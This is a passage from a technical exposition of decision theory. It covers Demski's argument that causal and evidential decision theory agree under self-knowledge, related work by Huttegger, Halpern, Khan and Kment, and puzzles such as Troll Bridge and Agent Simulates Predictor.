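Huttegger's own solution drops Skyrms's assumption that $g$ depends only on $x$. Under that assumption, the agent stops learning about herself as soon as the two acts have equal scores. But $g$ is still 0.1 at that point, so her act is evidence about the box and further thought could reveal more. Huttegger therefore treats $g$ as a separate quantity that keeps shrinking towards 0 for as long as she deliberates, whatever the value of $x$.

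Suppose $g$ starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of thought. One-boxing scores 7 more than two-boxing at first, then 3 more, then 1 more. The scores are equal when $g$ reaches 0.1, and two-boxing scores 0.5 more in the next round, when $g$ is 0.05. The agent leans towards one box at first, then changes direction and becomes certain that she will take both. Huttegger finds that EDT leads to two-boxing from almost every starting point under these assumptions, and that the result does not depend on the exact speed at which $g$ or $x$ changes. $g$ only has to fall below the level at which the acts score equally and stay there.

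The argument depends mainly on the assumption that $g$ shrinks towards 0, since EDT favours two-boxing whenever $g$ is small. Huttegger defends this assumption on the ground that deliberation gives an agent information about her own inclinations. LIEDT does not need the assumption when the predictor uses the agent's own inductor, because the introspection theorem implies that $g$ tends to 0.

Huttegger accepts that $g$ may not shrink enough if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by reflection. In that case she may take one box. He says such an agent does not see herself as acting with "integrity", meaning choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. She thinks something else influences her choice, and so regards herself partly as an outside observer would. An agent who follows CDT can also believe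 that her choice depends on something besides her reasons for it, but she takes both boxes anyway.

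## When self-knowledge makes the two theories agree

Huttegger's agent learns about herself as she deliberates, and EDT and CDT agree once she has learned enough. Abram Demski asked how much an agent needs to know for the two theories to agree exactly. He showed that it only needs to know its own action probabilities, if a few other assumptions hold. He recalls in *CDT=EDT?* that in mid-2017 he began examining his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality, and came to reject them all. The theorem came from that work and applies to an agent with a causal diagram of its problem. It doesn't address logical uncertainty.

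### The theorem and its proof

The diagram has a node $A$ for the action and a node $D$ for the mixed strategy from which the agent draws it. A strategy $d$ gives each action $a$ a probability $d(a)$. Other nodes stand for the rest of the problem, such as the program's code, the predictor's forecast and the contents of the box. Demski makes four assumptions:

1. Both theories use the same diagram with the same probabilities. CDT reads the arrows as causes, while EDT ignores them and uses only the joint distribution.
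2. Every action has at least some minimum probability $m$.
3. The agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its actions. This is a form of ratifiability, since the choice has to look best to an agent that knows it.
4. $D$ is the only direct cause of $A$. This is implementability: the action depends on nothing except the chosen strategy and a draw that nothing upstream influences.

Under either theory, an action may have a probability above $m$ only if no other action has a higher expected utility. An equilibrium is a strategy that meets this condition when the agent knows its own strategy. According to the theorem, EDT and CDT have the same equilibria.

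For the proof, let $x$ stand for everything apart from $D$ that is not an effect of the action, and $y$ for everything that is. Once the agent knows that $D = d$, the diagram gives

$$P(x, a, y \mid d) = P(x \mid d)\; d(a)\; P(y \mid x, a, d).$$

Without implementability, the middle factor would be $P(a \mid x, d)$, because the action could also depend on something in $x$. EDT conditions on the action, which means dividing by its probability, $d(a)$. CDT intervenes on the action, which means deleting the factor $d(a)$. Both operations leave

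$$P(x \mid d)\; P(y \mid x, a, d).$$

Each action therefore has the same expected utility under both theories, and the equilibrium condition is also the same. The minimum probability prevents EDT from dividing by zero.

This is a version of the tickle defence, as Demski acknowledges. $D$ takes the place of the beliefs and desires in Eells's argument, so the agent needs to know much less about itself. It need not know its code, its desires or the reasons behind its strategy, as long as it knows the probabilities they lead to.

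### Newcomb's problem with a known strategy

Let $D$ be the agent's probability of one-boxing. The predictor knows $D$ but can't foresee which action the agent will draw. She fills the opaque box with probability $D$. As in the version with a shared inductor, a full box is worth 10 and one-boxing costs 1.

Suppose first that the agent does not know its own strategy and thinks that $D$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Its action is then evidence about $D$:

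| Value of $D$ | Before acting | Given one-boxing | Given two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Given one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Given two-boxing, the probability is 0.18. Under EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 and two-boxing has 1.8, so EDT favours one-boxing. Under CDT, the box is full with probability 0.5 either way, so one-boxing has an expected value of 5 − 1 = 4 and two-boxing has 5, and CDT favours two-boxing.

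Now suppose the agent knows that $D$ is 0.9. The box is full with probability 0.9 whichever action the draw produces, so both theories assign 8 to one-boxing and 9 to two-boxing. $D = 0.9$ is therefore not an equilibrium, because it gives most of the probability to the worse action. Two-boxing also leads by 1 at every other value of $D$, so the only equilibrium is for the agent to one-box with the minimum probability.

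Both theories also favour defection in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy if the copy has the same strategy but makes its own random draw.

The theorem does not specify which equilibrium to choose when there are several. A CDT agent and an EDT agent could still settle at different ones, and so could LICDT and LIEDT.

### Whether there is an equilibrium at all

The theorem would hold only vacuously for a problem with no equilibrium, and Demski did not prove that an equilibrium always exists. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, gives two conditions that together guarantee a ratifiable strategy. Randomising must carry no penalty, so that a mixture of two acts yields the corresponding mixture of their payoffs. A mixture must also provide no evidence of its own, so that the agent's beliefs given a half-and-half mixture are the average of its beliefs given each act.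 The proof applies Kakutani's theorem, as Nash's proof that equilibria exist did.

Halpern shows how the second condition can fail. A predictor hides \$1,000 in a red or a blue box. If she expects the agent to take one box, she puts the money in the other, and if she expects it to randomise, she puts the money in the red box. No strategy is ratifiable, because an agent that settles on either box would prefer the other, and an agent that settles on any mixture would prefer to take red for certain.

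Demski's minimum probability produces an equilibrium in this example. His agent always randomises, so the money is always in the red box and the agent takes red as often as it can. But there is again no equilibrium if the predictor puts the money in the blue box when the agent's probability of taking red is above 0.9, and in the red box otherwise. The agent should then lower its probability of red to the minimum whenever it is above 0.9, and raise it to the maximum otherwise. Halpern's proof uses the second condition to make expected utilities vary continuously with the strategy, and a predictor with a threshold makes them discontinuous.

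A fee for randomising can also remove every equilibrium. If rock-paper-scissors players pay a small fee whenever they randomise, each would rather pick the best reply to the other's most likely move and save the fee. But two players who never randomise are not in equilibrium, because at least one would want to switch. Harper called cases without a ratifiable act "genuinely pathological". Halpern disagrees because randomising takes mental effort, so a fee for it seems reasonable. The thief program would not pay this fee because it never makes a random draw.

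### Knowing the strategy approximately

An agent that evaluates actions exactly has a problem when two actions tie. In the thief's problem the two houses are equally good at $D = 3/4$, but neither EDT nor CDT gives a reason to choose the first house exactly three times in four. A program that always breaks ties in favour of the second house would go there for certain, so 3/4 would not be its strategy. One could conclude that the problem lies in requiring self-knowledge.

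Demski's second version of the result avoids ties by making the choice a continuous function of the agent's beliefs. For example, the probability of one-boxing might fall steadily from 0.99 to 0.01 as the expected utility of two-boxing rises from 0.1 below that of one-boxing to 0.1 above it. When one action is clearly better, the agent still nearly always takes it. Because the function is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium for each theory.

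In this version, the agent also needs only approximate knowledge of its strategy. Let $d^*$ be the true one. The agent rules out every strategy $d$ for which $\ln d(a)$ differs from $\ln d^*(a)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ for some action $a$. (Here $\varepsilon$ measures error in self-knowledge and has nothing to do with exploration.) Whatever upstream fact $x$ the agent supposes, the probability of $a$ given $x$ is an average over the remaining strategies, so it lies between $d^*(a)e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $d^*(a)e^{\varepsilon}$. For two rival upstream facts $x$ and $x'$, Bayes' theorem gives

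$$\frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x' \mid a)} = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x')} \cdot \frac{P(x)}{P(x')} \;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon}\,\frac{P(x)}{P(x')}.$$

So the action can shift the odds on anything upstream of it by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this factor is about 1.02. If the agent gives odds of 9 to 1 that the box is full, one-boxing can raise them to at most 9.18 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.900 to 0.902.

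The two actions can shift the odds in opposite directions, and the resulting difference in the probability of a full box is at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{2\varepsilon} + 1},$$

which for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is just under 0.1, the gap that EDT needs to favour one-boxing. An agent with that much self-knowledge takes both boxes under either theory. If its true probability of two-boxing is 0.1, for instance, it has to know that this probability lies between about 0.090 and 0.111.

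Using logarithms matters for rare actions. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if $D$ exceeds 0.01, and the agent thinks $D$ is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.021. The agent knows $D$ to within about 0.01 of the midpoint, but one-boxing is 21 times as likely under the second value as under the first. Conditioning on one-boxing therefore raises the probability of a full box from 0.5 to about 0.95. Under EDT, one-boxing scores about 8.5 and two-boxing about 4.9, and the theories disagree. A logical inductor avoids this in the long run because its error about its action probabilities tends to zero, while exploration keeps those probabilities above a fixed minimum.

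As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the scores under EDT and CDT get closer, and the two continuous rules must agree more closely. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the original Newcomb example, two-boxing leads by 1 under CDT and by at least 0.5 under EDT, so the rule above gives one-boxing a probability of 0.01 under both theories. When actions have nearly equal scores, a given EDT agent and a given CDT agent need not settle near each other, but for each equilibrium of the original theorem one can design continuous rules for both theories that settle close to it.

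### When the strategy is only a belief

Most agents don't choose by a random draw. Demski calls mixed strategies an "ontological artifact", since an agent takes one action or another, and he thinks implementability requires an absurd degree of trust in the agent's randomising. His third version drops the draw and makes $D$ the agent's beliefs about its own action. Given $D$, the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, so $D$ determines the action. The agent's uncertainty about itself comes from incentives against being predictable, as with the thief.

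The agent's knowledge of $D$ has to be approximate here. If a rock-paper-scissors player insisted on knowing exactly what she would do, and her opponent could follow her reasoning, she might revise her plan forever. Demski argues that as the error in the agent's self-knowledge shrinks to zero, $D$ again screens off the action from everything upstream.

However, the bound of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ no longer applies, because it assumed that all the strategies the agent considers possible give an action nearly the same probability. When belief determines action, the thief can choose the first house with probability 1 at a belief of 0.7499 and the second with probability 1 at a belief of 0.7501. The action then reveals which belief the thief had, however close the two values are.

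That does no harm if everything else varies continuously with $D$. A guard who spends 74.99% of the night at the first house instead of 75.01% changes the average payoff there by 0.0006. But if the guard stays at the second house whenever $D$ is below 3/4 and at the first house otherwise, the thief's action reveals where the guard is, even if the two possible beliefs are 0.749999 and 0.750001. Demski therefore requires a continuous relationship between $D$ and its causes. The guard example shows that anything else depending on $D$ needs the same condition.

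This version is closest to a logical inductor, which learns its action probabilities but can't tell which side of a threshold they are on. It is also the least finished of the three. Demski calls the arguments "fairly rudimentary", and for this version he leaves open how to define expected utility conditional on an action the agent is certain not to take.

### How the agent comes to know itself

The theorem assumes that the agent has self-knowledge. Demski suggests that a program could get it by reasoning about its source code, by remembering what it did in similar situations, or by following a rule that searches for strategies consistent with their own prediction. He adds that defenders of CDT cannot reasonably reject this requirement, because they have used ratifiability to fix problems with their own theory. He responds to the worry that advanced AI systems might be unable to know themselves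 this well by citing research, from probabilistic truth predicates to logical induction, which suggests that they could. Those results concern idealised reasoners, so they show that such knowledge involves no paradox, but not whether a practical system will have it.

It also matters exactly what the agent knows. Huttegger's agent deliberates until her act is no longer evidence about the state of the world, and Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, finds that this is not always enough for the theories to agree. Her test case is Death in Damascus, a version of the story about Death and the traveller. Tereza can stay in Damascus or pay 1 to flee to Aleppo, and surviving is worth 10:

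| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Tereza's act is no longer evidence of where Death is, and let $q$ be her probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth $10q$ and fleeing is worth $9(1-q) - q = 9 - 10q$, so staying is better only if $q$ is above 0.45. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better whatever the agent believes about the prediction, so any deliberation that removes the correlation ends in two-boxing. In Damascus, Tereza's choice depends on the value of $q$ when the correlation disappears, and therefore on how she deliberates. Khan concludes that reconciling the two theories would require further, questionable assumptions about how self-knowledge grows.

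If Death knows Tereza's strategy but not her draw, and goes to each city with the same probability as she does, Demski's assumptions also determine $q$. Her probability that Death is in Aleppo then equals her probability of fleeing. The two options are equally good when she flees with probability 0.45, which is the only equilibrium under either theory.

### Scoring actions or scoring strategies

Demski's agents choose a mixed strategy but score single actions. If agents instead score the strategies themselves and pick the best one, which may seem more natural, the two theories can disagree again.

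In Newcomb's problem with a minimum probability of 0.01, an agent with strategy $d$ expects $10d$ from the opaque box and loses $d$ on average by one-boxing. EDT scores the strategy at $9d$ and chooses 0.99, for an average of 8.91. CDT's answer depends on what the predictor examined. If she read the strategy itself, her forecast is an effect of $D$, so CDT also chooses 0.99. If she read the code that produces $D$, intervening on $D$ does not change her forecast. With $q$ as the probability of a full box, CDT then scores the strategy at $10q - d$ and chooses 0.01. What the predictor examined made no difference at the level of actions, because the forecast is not an effect of the draw in either case.

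Demski defends scoring actions by arguing that scoring strategies conflicts with self-knowledge. An agent that knows its strategy is 0.01 gives every other strategy a probability of zero, so under EDT it can't compare them. He admits in a footnote that this reasoning is "much too fast". One weakness is that the agent could define its expectation for an excluded strategy as a limit of cases where that strategy has a small probability, which is how he later treats excluded actions.

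This choice greatly affects utility. The agent that scores actions settles at $D = 0.01$ and averages a utility of 0.09, about a hundredth of what the agent that scores strategies gets under EDT. Demski accepts this loss and thinks an agent should recover such gains by choosing policies in advance or by bargaining. He doesn't think a better account of what would follow from a single action will provide them.

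### The demand for a single diagram

Demski thinks a fair comparison requires the first assumption, since the theories would otherwise be applied to different problems. But an agent with limited computing power may have causal beliefs that conflict with its other beliefs, and a defender of either theory could say that these are the cases where the choice of theory matters. Demski sets them aside because he does not think it makes sense to judge a theory on an inconsistent decision problem. A defender of EDT could also deny that every problem has a sensible causal structure.

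Some problems do not fit this kind of diagram well. In a note added later, Demski wrote that the framework cannot express XOR Blackmail and that he had become much less optimistic about his general argument. Paying the blackmailer clearly does not prevent the disaster, but an agent that learned about causes by exploring would conclude that it does. Demski could not say where the intuitive notion of causality in this case comes from, or whether to trust it.

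Sharing a diagram also contributes less to the theories' agreement than it may appear to. A critic of a similar argument points out that the chains $A \to B \to C$ and $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ can represent the same probabilities. Suppose the prediction is still correlated with the action after the agent learns its strategy. A diagram with an arrow from the prediction to the action could then have the same joint distribution as one with an arrow from the action to the prediction. EDT gives the same advice for both, but CDT favours two-boxing with the first diagram and, if the correlation is strong enough, one-boxing with the second. Implementability rules out the first diagram, which is much of the reason the theories agree.

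### Does implementability assume the conclusion?

A defender of EDT might object that implementability builds causal reasoning into EDT. CDT intervenes on the action, which makes it independent of everything upstream. An EDT agent that knows its strategy and accepts implementability already treats its action the same way. On this view, the theorem shows only that EDT agrees with CDT once the evidence that made them differ is gone.

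There is some truth in this, since the proof takes only a few lines once the assumptions are granted. But the independence is a claim about probabilities, and an EDT agent can test it without any concept of causation. Suppose an agent has played Newcomb's problem 1,000 times with $D = 0.5$, and the box was full in about half of the rounds where it one-boxed and about half of those where it two-boxed. The agent then has good evidence that its draws are independent of whether the box is full, and EDT requires it to act on that evidence. If the box was instead full in 95% of the one-boxing rounds and 5% of the two-boxing rounds, the agent has equally good evidence against implementability.

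Demski replies that if something upstream influences a CDT agent's draws, the agent cannot run a proper experiment, though it may think it can. From the second record, it would infer that one-boxing fills the box, as LICDT does with a predictor that knows the action. Its causal diagram would have an arrow from the action to the box, so CDT would favour one-boxing, as EDT does. An agent that learns its causal diagram from its own experiments will therefore end up with one in which implementability holds. Thought experiments in which implementability fails would then be little guide to how the two theories perform in practice.

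Demski himself thinks this reply is "not very strong" because he has doubts about randomising. The reply also covers only agents whose causal beliefs come from their own experiments. An agent that knows the predictor sealed the box yesterday has another reason to deny that today's action causally affects the box, so CDT would still recommend taking both boxes.

Philosophers have defended similar assumptions without appealing to experiments. Frank Ramsey held that a person's present choice is not evidence for her about any past event, although it may be evidence for other people or for her later on. If Ramsey is right, an agent's own beliefs already include the independence that CDT imposes. Huttegger claims only that we should expect this independence of an agent who acts with integrity, with no hidden influence on her choice. In Demski's diagram, such an influence would be a second arrow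 into $A$. Huttegger does not think it is irrational to believe that such influences exist, so implementability can fail for a rational agent.

### Limits in place of a minimum probability

Only EDT needs the minimum probability, because CDT intervenes on actions, and intervening on an action makes sense even if the agent is certain not to take it. The agent already knows the structure of its problem, so it learns nothing from acting at random. A critic of EDT could object that the theory fails without the minimum probability and that the theorem includes it only to prevent that failure.

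The remedy, as with conditional oracles, is to take a limit, here over a sequence of agents with ever smaller minimum probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with minimum probability $m$ has its equilibrium at $D = m$, where one-boxing scores $10m - 1$ and two-boxing scores $10m$. As $m$ shrinks to zero, these scores approach −1 and 0. An agent that is certain to two-box can therefore still assign one-boxing a score, and it is the same score CDT gives. The theorem holds for every agent in the sequence, so the two theories also agree in the limit.

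According to Demski, *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* shows that such limits are compatible with self-knowledge. He notes that they also have a basis in probability theory. One can add infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, to the number system and give an excluded action an infinitesimal probability. Conditioning on that action is then ordinary division. Karl Popper's axioms give much the same result by taking conditional probabilities as basic, so they are defined even when the condition has probability zero.

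As an action's probability approaches zero, the limit of what the agent expects from it can depend on why the agent might take it. For the robot that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, turning right still looks bad in the limit, however small the chance of damage becomes. If it turned right because of an independent draw, the limit would describe a robot in working order. Implementability guarantees an independent draw, because it makes $P(x \mid a, d)$ equal to $P(x \mid d)$ whenever the action has positive probability. As long as $P(x \mid d)$ varies continuously with the strategy, every sequence of such draws that approaches the same strategy has the same limit. An agent without that guarantee has to decide which small doubts about itself to imagine, and Demski leaves open how an agent using EDT would choose them.

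## Predictors that know more than the agent

An agent that knows its own mixed strategy may still face a predictor that knows which action the agent will draw. The action is then correlated with the forecast even when the strategy is known, so implementability fails and CDT and EDT can disagree again.

### Death in Damascus with a perfect predictor

Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Fleeing lowers her utility by 1, and surviving adds 10. When Death knew only her strategy, both theories had the same equilibrium, in which she fled with probability 0.45. Suppose instead that Death foresees exactly where she will be, whatever method she uses to decide.

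Tereza expects Death to be waiting in whichever city she chooses, so if she fled she would pay the fare and still die. Under EDT, staying is therefore worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1, so she stays.

Under CDT, Death is already in one of the cities and her choice cannot move him. Neither city is a ratifiable choice, so her only stable strategy is again to flee with probability 0.45. CDT treats her draw as independent of where Death is, so it gives her a chance of survival of

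$$0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.495.$$

| | Expected utility under her own theory | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| EDT: stay | 0 | 0 |
| CDT: flee 45% of the time | 4.5 | −0.45 |

The CDT agent does not doubt Death's accuracy. If asked whether she would survive, she could answer that she certainly wouldn't. She arrives at the figure of 0.495 only because she evaluates each action as an intervention that leaves Death where he is. Abram Demski compares her to someone frantically randomising in the hope that Death will slip up.

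### The law of logical causality

Demski proposed to remove this disagreement by restricting the causal diagrams that CDT may use. Under his "law of logical causality", an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that action. The agent already knows its strategy $d$, so for an event $E$ the rule is

$$P(a \mid E, d) \neq d(a) \text{ for some action } a \;\Rightarrow\; E \text{ is an effect of the action.}$$

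Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 0.5 in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor knows only this strategy, learning that she forecast one-boxing leaves the probability at 0.5, and her forecast can stay among the causes. If she knows the action, learning the same forecast raises the probability to 1, so the agent must treat the forecast as an effect of its action. With a full box worth 10 and a penalty of 1 for one-boxing, CDT then assigns 9 to one-boxing and 0 to two-boxing. In the Damascus case, Death's location becomes an effect of Tereza's choice, so she stays under both CDT and EDT.

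The law turns implementability into a rule for drawing causal diagrams. Anything that would have been a second cause of the action is drawn as an effect of it instead. LICDT follows the law without being told to, because it learns about causes from experiments that a perfect predictor can foresee.

The drawback is that the law's notion of "effect" often differs from the ordinary one. Suppose a lesion makes a woman's hand jerk towards her cigarettes after she has decided whether to smoke. She expects to smoke with probability 0.1, but would raise this to 0.5 if she learned that she had the lesion. Under the law, the lesion is an effect of her smoking, which gives her a reason to abstain. The law also makes a CDT agent pay in XOR Blackmail. Once the letter has arrived, the agent would infer from news of a disaster that it is going to refuse, so the disaster counts as an effect of refusing.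 Demski described the proposal as far from watertight and badly in need of formalisation.

### Two copies that cannot both be causes

One commenter objected with a case in which two deterministic copies of an agent are far apart, have the same information and must each choose an action. Neither copy knows what it will do, but each is sure that both will do the same thing. Learning the other's action would therefore tell a copy its own, so by the law each copy must treat the other's action as an effect of its own. But the two actions cannot be effects of each other, because a causal diagram has no loops.

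Demski replied that he meant an improved CDT that uses logical rather than physical causality. An agent with a perfect copy should think of itself as controlling the copy. Each copy can then draw a diagram with its own action at the top, and under this CDT both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

This gives each copy a usable diagram, but no single diagram of both copies can still satisfy the law from both points of view. An observer could add a node for the computation that the copies share, with arrows to both actions. An agent that intervenes on that node follows something close to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. Many defenders of CDT would not call this CDT, since they hold that a distant copy's action is outside the agent's control. In these cases, Demski gets EDT to agree with a theory that those defenders reject.

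### Following EDT in proportion to determinism

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment keeps the ordinary notion of causation but limits its role. One of his starting points is a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. In this bet, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. Let $P$ be the proposition that they determine that she will not raise her arm.

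| | $P$ is true | $P$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | 10 | −1 |
| Keep arm down | 1 | −10 |

She cannot affect the past or the laws, so under CDT raising her arm scores 9 more than keeping it down, whatever her probability for $P$. But if she raises it, $P$ is false and she loses 1, whereas if she keeps it down, $P$ is true and she wins 1. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down.

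Kment's diagnosis is that CDT evaluates an act alongside facts that rule the act out. Call a fact unaffected if the agent's decision has no causal influence on it, as with the past and the laws of nature. An agent should hold such facts fixed and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all of them. If the unaffected facts determine what she does, this amounts to conditioning on the act, and she should follow EDT. If they leave her act open, she should follow CDT. An agent who is unsure averages the two:

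$$U(a) = w_a\,EU_{\text{EDT}}(a \mid \text{determined}) + (1 - w_a)\,EU_{\text{CDT}}(a \mid \text{not determined}),$$

where $w_a$ is her probability that the unaffected facts determine her act, given that they are compatible with $a$.

For example, suppose an agent facing a 99% accurate predictor gives a probability of 0.5 to her act being determined. If it is determined, she thinks either act equally likely. If it isn't, she gives the box a probability of 0.5 of being full. The weight on the determined case is then 0.25/0.75, or one third, for both acts. One-boxing scores about 6.6 (a third of 9.9 plus two thirds of 5) and two-boxing scores about 4.4 (a third of 1.1 plus two thirds of 6). With the other figures unchanged, she should one-box if she gives determinism a probability above about 0.19.

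Demski's law depends on whether the forecast is correlated with the action, whereas Kment's rule depends on whether the action is determined by facts it doesn't affect. They differ when a predictor is always right about an action that nothing determines. Under Demski's law, the forecast is an effect of the action, so the agent one-boxes, but Kment recommends two-boxing. Under Kment's rule, a program that is certain that its code, its inputs and the laws of nature fix its output would follow EDT. It would stay in Damascus but also pay in XOR Blackmail.

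Kment has to give up the principle usually used to argue for two-boxing, that one act is better than another if it does better in every state of the world that the choice doesn't affect. His theory also uses possible worlds to describe uncertainty. These worlds don't represent uncertainty about mathematical facts, which is the kind a program has when it knows its code and inputs.

### Troll Bridge

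In Damascus, the agent's evidence about Death is accurate. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which an agent reaches a false conclusion about an action because of what taking it would reveal about the agent's reasoning. Demski presented the problem as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

An agent can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or wade through a stream, for a utility of 0. A troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, for a utility of −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a defective reason. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if Peano arithmetic, the theory in which the agent looks for proofs, is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that crossing is a good idea. Peano arithmetic is almost certainly consistent, so the bridge is safe.

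A simple agent of the kind in Eisenstat's *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* crosses exactly when it finds a proof that crossing yields 10. Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can run inside Peano arithmetic:

1. Suppose that $\varphi$ has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing yields 10. Together with $\varphi$, this proves that the agent does not cross.
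3. But one can also check the agent's proof and follow its program, which proves that it does cross.
4. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. Hence $\varphi$ is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, it has one.

So there is a proof that crossing is fatal. If the theory is consistent, there is no proof that crossing yields 10, so the agent wades through the stream.

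Staying off the bridge is a reasonable choice for this agent, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. Demski worries about the agent's reason for staying off. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, although anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic can see that the bridge would hold. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

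A commenter found the reasoning sane because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski answers with the example of a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She rejects the move because she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves. Demski thinks she should work out what follows from the move before deciding whether it is foolish.

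Eisenstat originally used Troll Bridge to argue against a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about counterfactuals. Garrabrant had proposed that B is a genuine consequence of supposing A if the proof that A implies B is much shorter than any proof that A implies not-B. In Troll Bridge, "crossing yields −10" has a proof and "crossing does not yield −10" has none, so the conjecture wrongly implies that −10 is a genuine consequence of crossing. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* offered a repaired conjecture, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

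### The troll and the exploring agent

An agent that uses probabilities should do better, because it can weigh a small risk of disaster against a likely gain. Suppose such an agent is certain of everything it can prove, takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule.

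Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then prefers the stream, so it could cross only because of the zero-probability rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again implies that it is provable. The agent therefore refuses to cross, however unlikely it thinks the zero-probability case is. It would still refuse if the explosion caused a loss of only 0.000001 and a safe crossing were worth 10.

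Random exploration does not help if the troll also treats it as a defective reason for crossing. The argument for a given day is almost the same as before. If the agent had a proof that crossing that day yields −10, it could cross only by exploring, and the troll would punish it. So the agent can prove that crossing that day yields −10, even though crossing by choice would be safe.

LICDT fails here without any help from Löb. It scores crossing by what happens when it crosses while exploring, and that is always −10. LIEDT may begin well. If it crosses by choice on 98% of days and by exploration on another 1%, crossing yields

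$$\frac{0.98 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-10)}{0.99} \approx 9.8$$

on average. Demski says that such an agent might cross safely for a long time and then stop when it notices the Löbian argument. From then on it would cross only while exploring, so every new crossing would end in an explosion and seem to confirm its belief.

Demski does not give the proof for a logical inductor. A commenter doubted that the argument carries over, because an agent that is certain only of what it has had time to prove has only finitely many theorems, and Löb's theorem does not apply to such a system. Demski replied that the agent only needs to respect the proofs it sees and to see this one eventually. LIEDT's failure is therefore less firmly established than the proof-based agent's.

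The troll exploits the device that lets an agent evaluate actions it does not take. The chicken rule, the rule for actions of probability zero, the probability floor and random exploration all prevent an agent from becoming certain that it will avoid an action. An agent without such a device is open to spurious proofs, as in the 5-and-10 problem, or has to divide by zero. But each device would, in some circumstances, make the agent act for a reason other than the merits of the action, and the troll can make those circumstances fatal. Changing the device does not help, because one can change the troll to match.

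Such a troll can also harm an agent that explores but does no logical reasoning. If the agent starts out expecting crossing to be bad, it crosses only when exploring, and each explosion confirms its expectation. If it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses by choice and keeps doing so. Its failure therefore depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the Löbian argument applies to an agent that reasons logically even if that agent starts out optimistic.

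The law of logical causality makes this problem worse. News that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent would change the first agent's probability of crossing, so the law treats inconsistency as an effect of crossing. Demski accepted this reading and thought it caused the agent's problem. He suspected that his argument for the law does not work for Troll Bridge. Banning environments that respond to exploration would exclude Troll Bridge, but would not explain what the agent should believe about the bridge. *Troll Bridge* leaves open whether to look for a full theory of logical counterfactuals or to accept that agents will be vulnerable to such reasoning.

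### Agent Simulates Predictor

More computing power can also hurt an agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010 and Slepnev publicised in a 2011 post, the predictor has much less computing power than the agent but can still reason about the agent's program. The agent has time to run the predictor's program and learn the forecast before it chooses.

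Once the agent knows the forecast, it also knows what the box contains. Two-boxing then pays 1 more whether the box is full or empty, so it takes both. The predictor can see from the program's structure, without simulating its long computation, that it will two-box whatever it learns, so she leaves the box empty. The agent gets 1, while a simpler program that always one-boxes gets 10.

CDT and EDT agree here because the agent learns nothing from its action about a forecast it already knows. LIEDT and LICDT therefore both take two boxes. For the same reason, Demski's law gives no grounds for treating the forecast as an effect of the action.

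*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses agents that rely on proofs. In its models, the agent's formal system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that the agent has no reason to trust the predictor and is right to two-box. The post still describes it as worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields nothing and has no proof that it yields the large prize.

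The agent here is easy to predict, even for a weaker predictor, because it takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. No weak predictor could be reliable against every stronger agent, since such an agent could learn the forecast and do the opposite.

### Choosing the policy first

Demski long held that two-boxing and defection in such cases need a separate solution. On this view, the agent is right that two-boxing would yield more once the forecast is fixed, but it errs by using everything it knows to choose a single action. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy in advance and follows it. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that chooses its policy before working out the forecast compares one-boxing, which yields 10, with two-boxing, which yields 1.

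For an agent with logical uncertainty, "before" means an earlier stage of its computation. The agent may not yet understand how the predictor works if it chooses too early, but it already knows the forecast if it waits too long. Updateless decision theory also assumes a fixed set of initial probabilities from which to judge policies, whereas a logical inductor revises its probabilities as it computes. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (January 2019), Demski writes that he spent much effort trying to turn logical uncertainty into something fixed and now thinks this approach is probably doomed.

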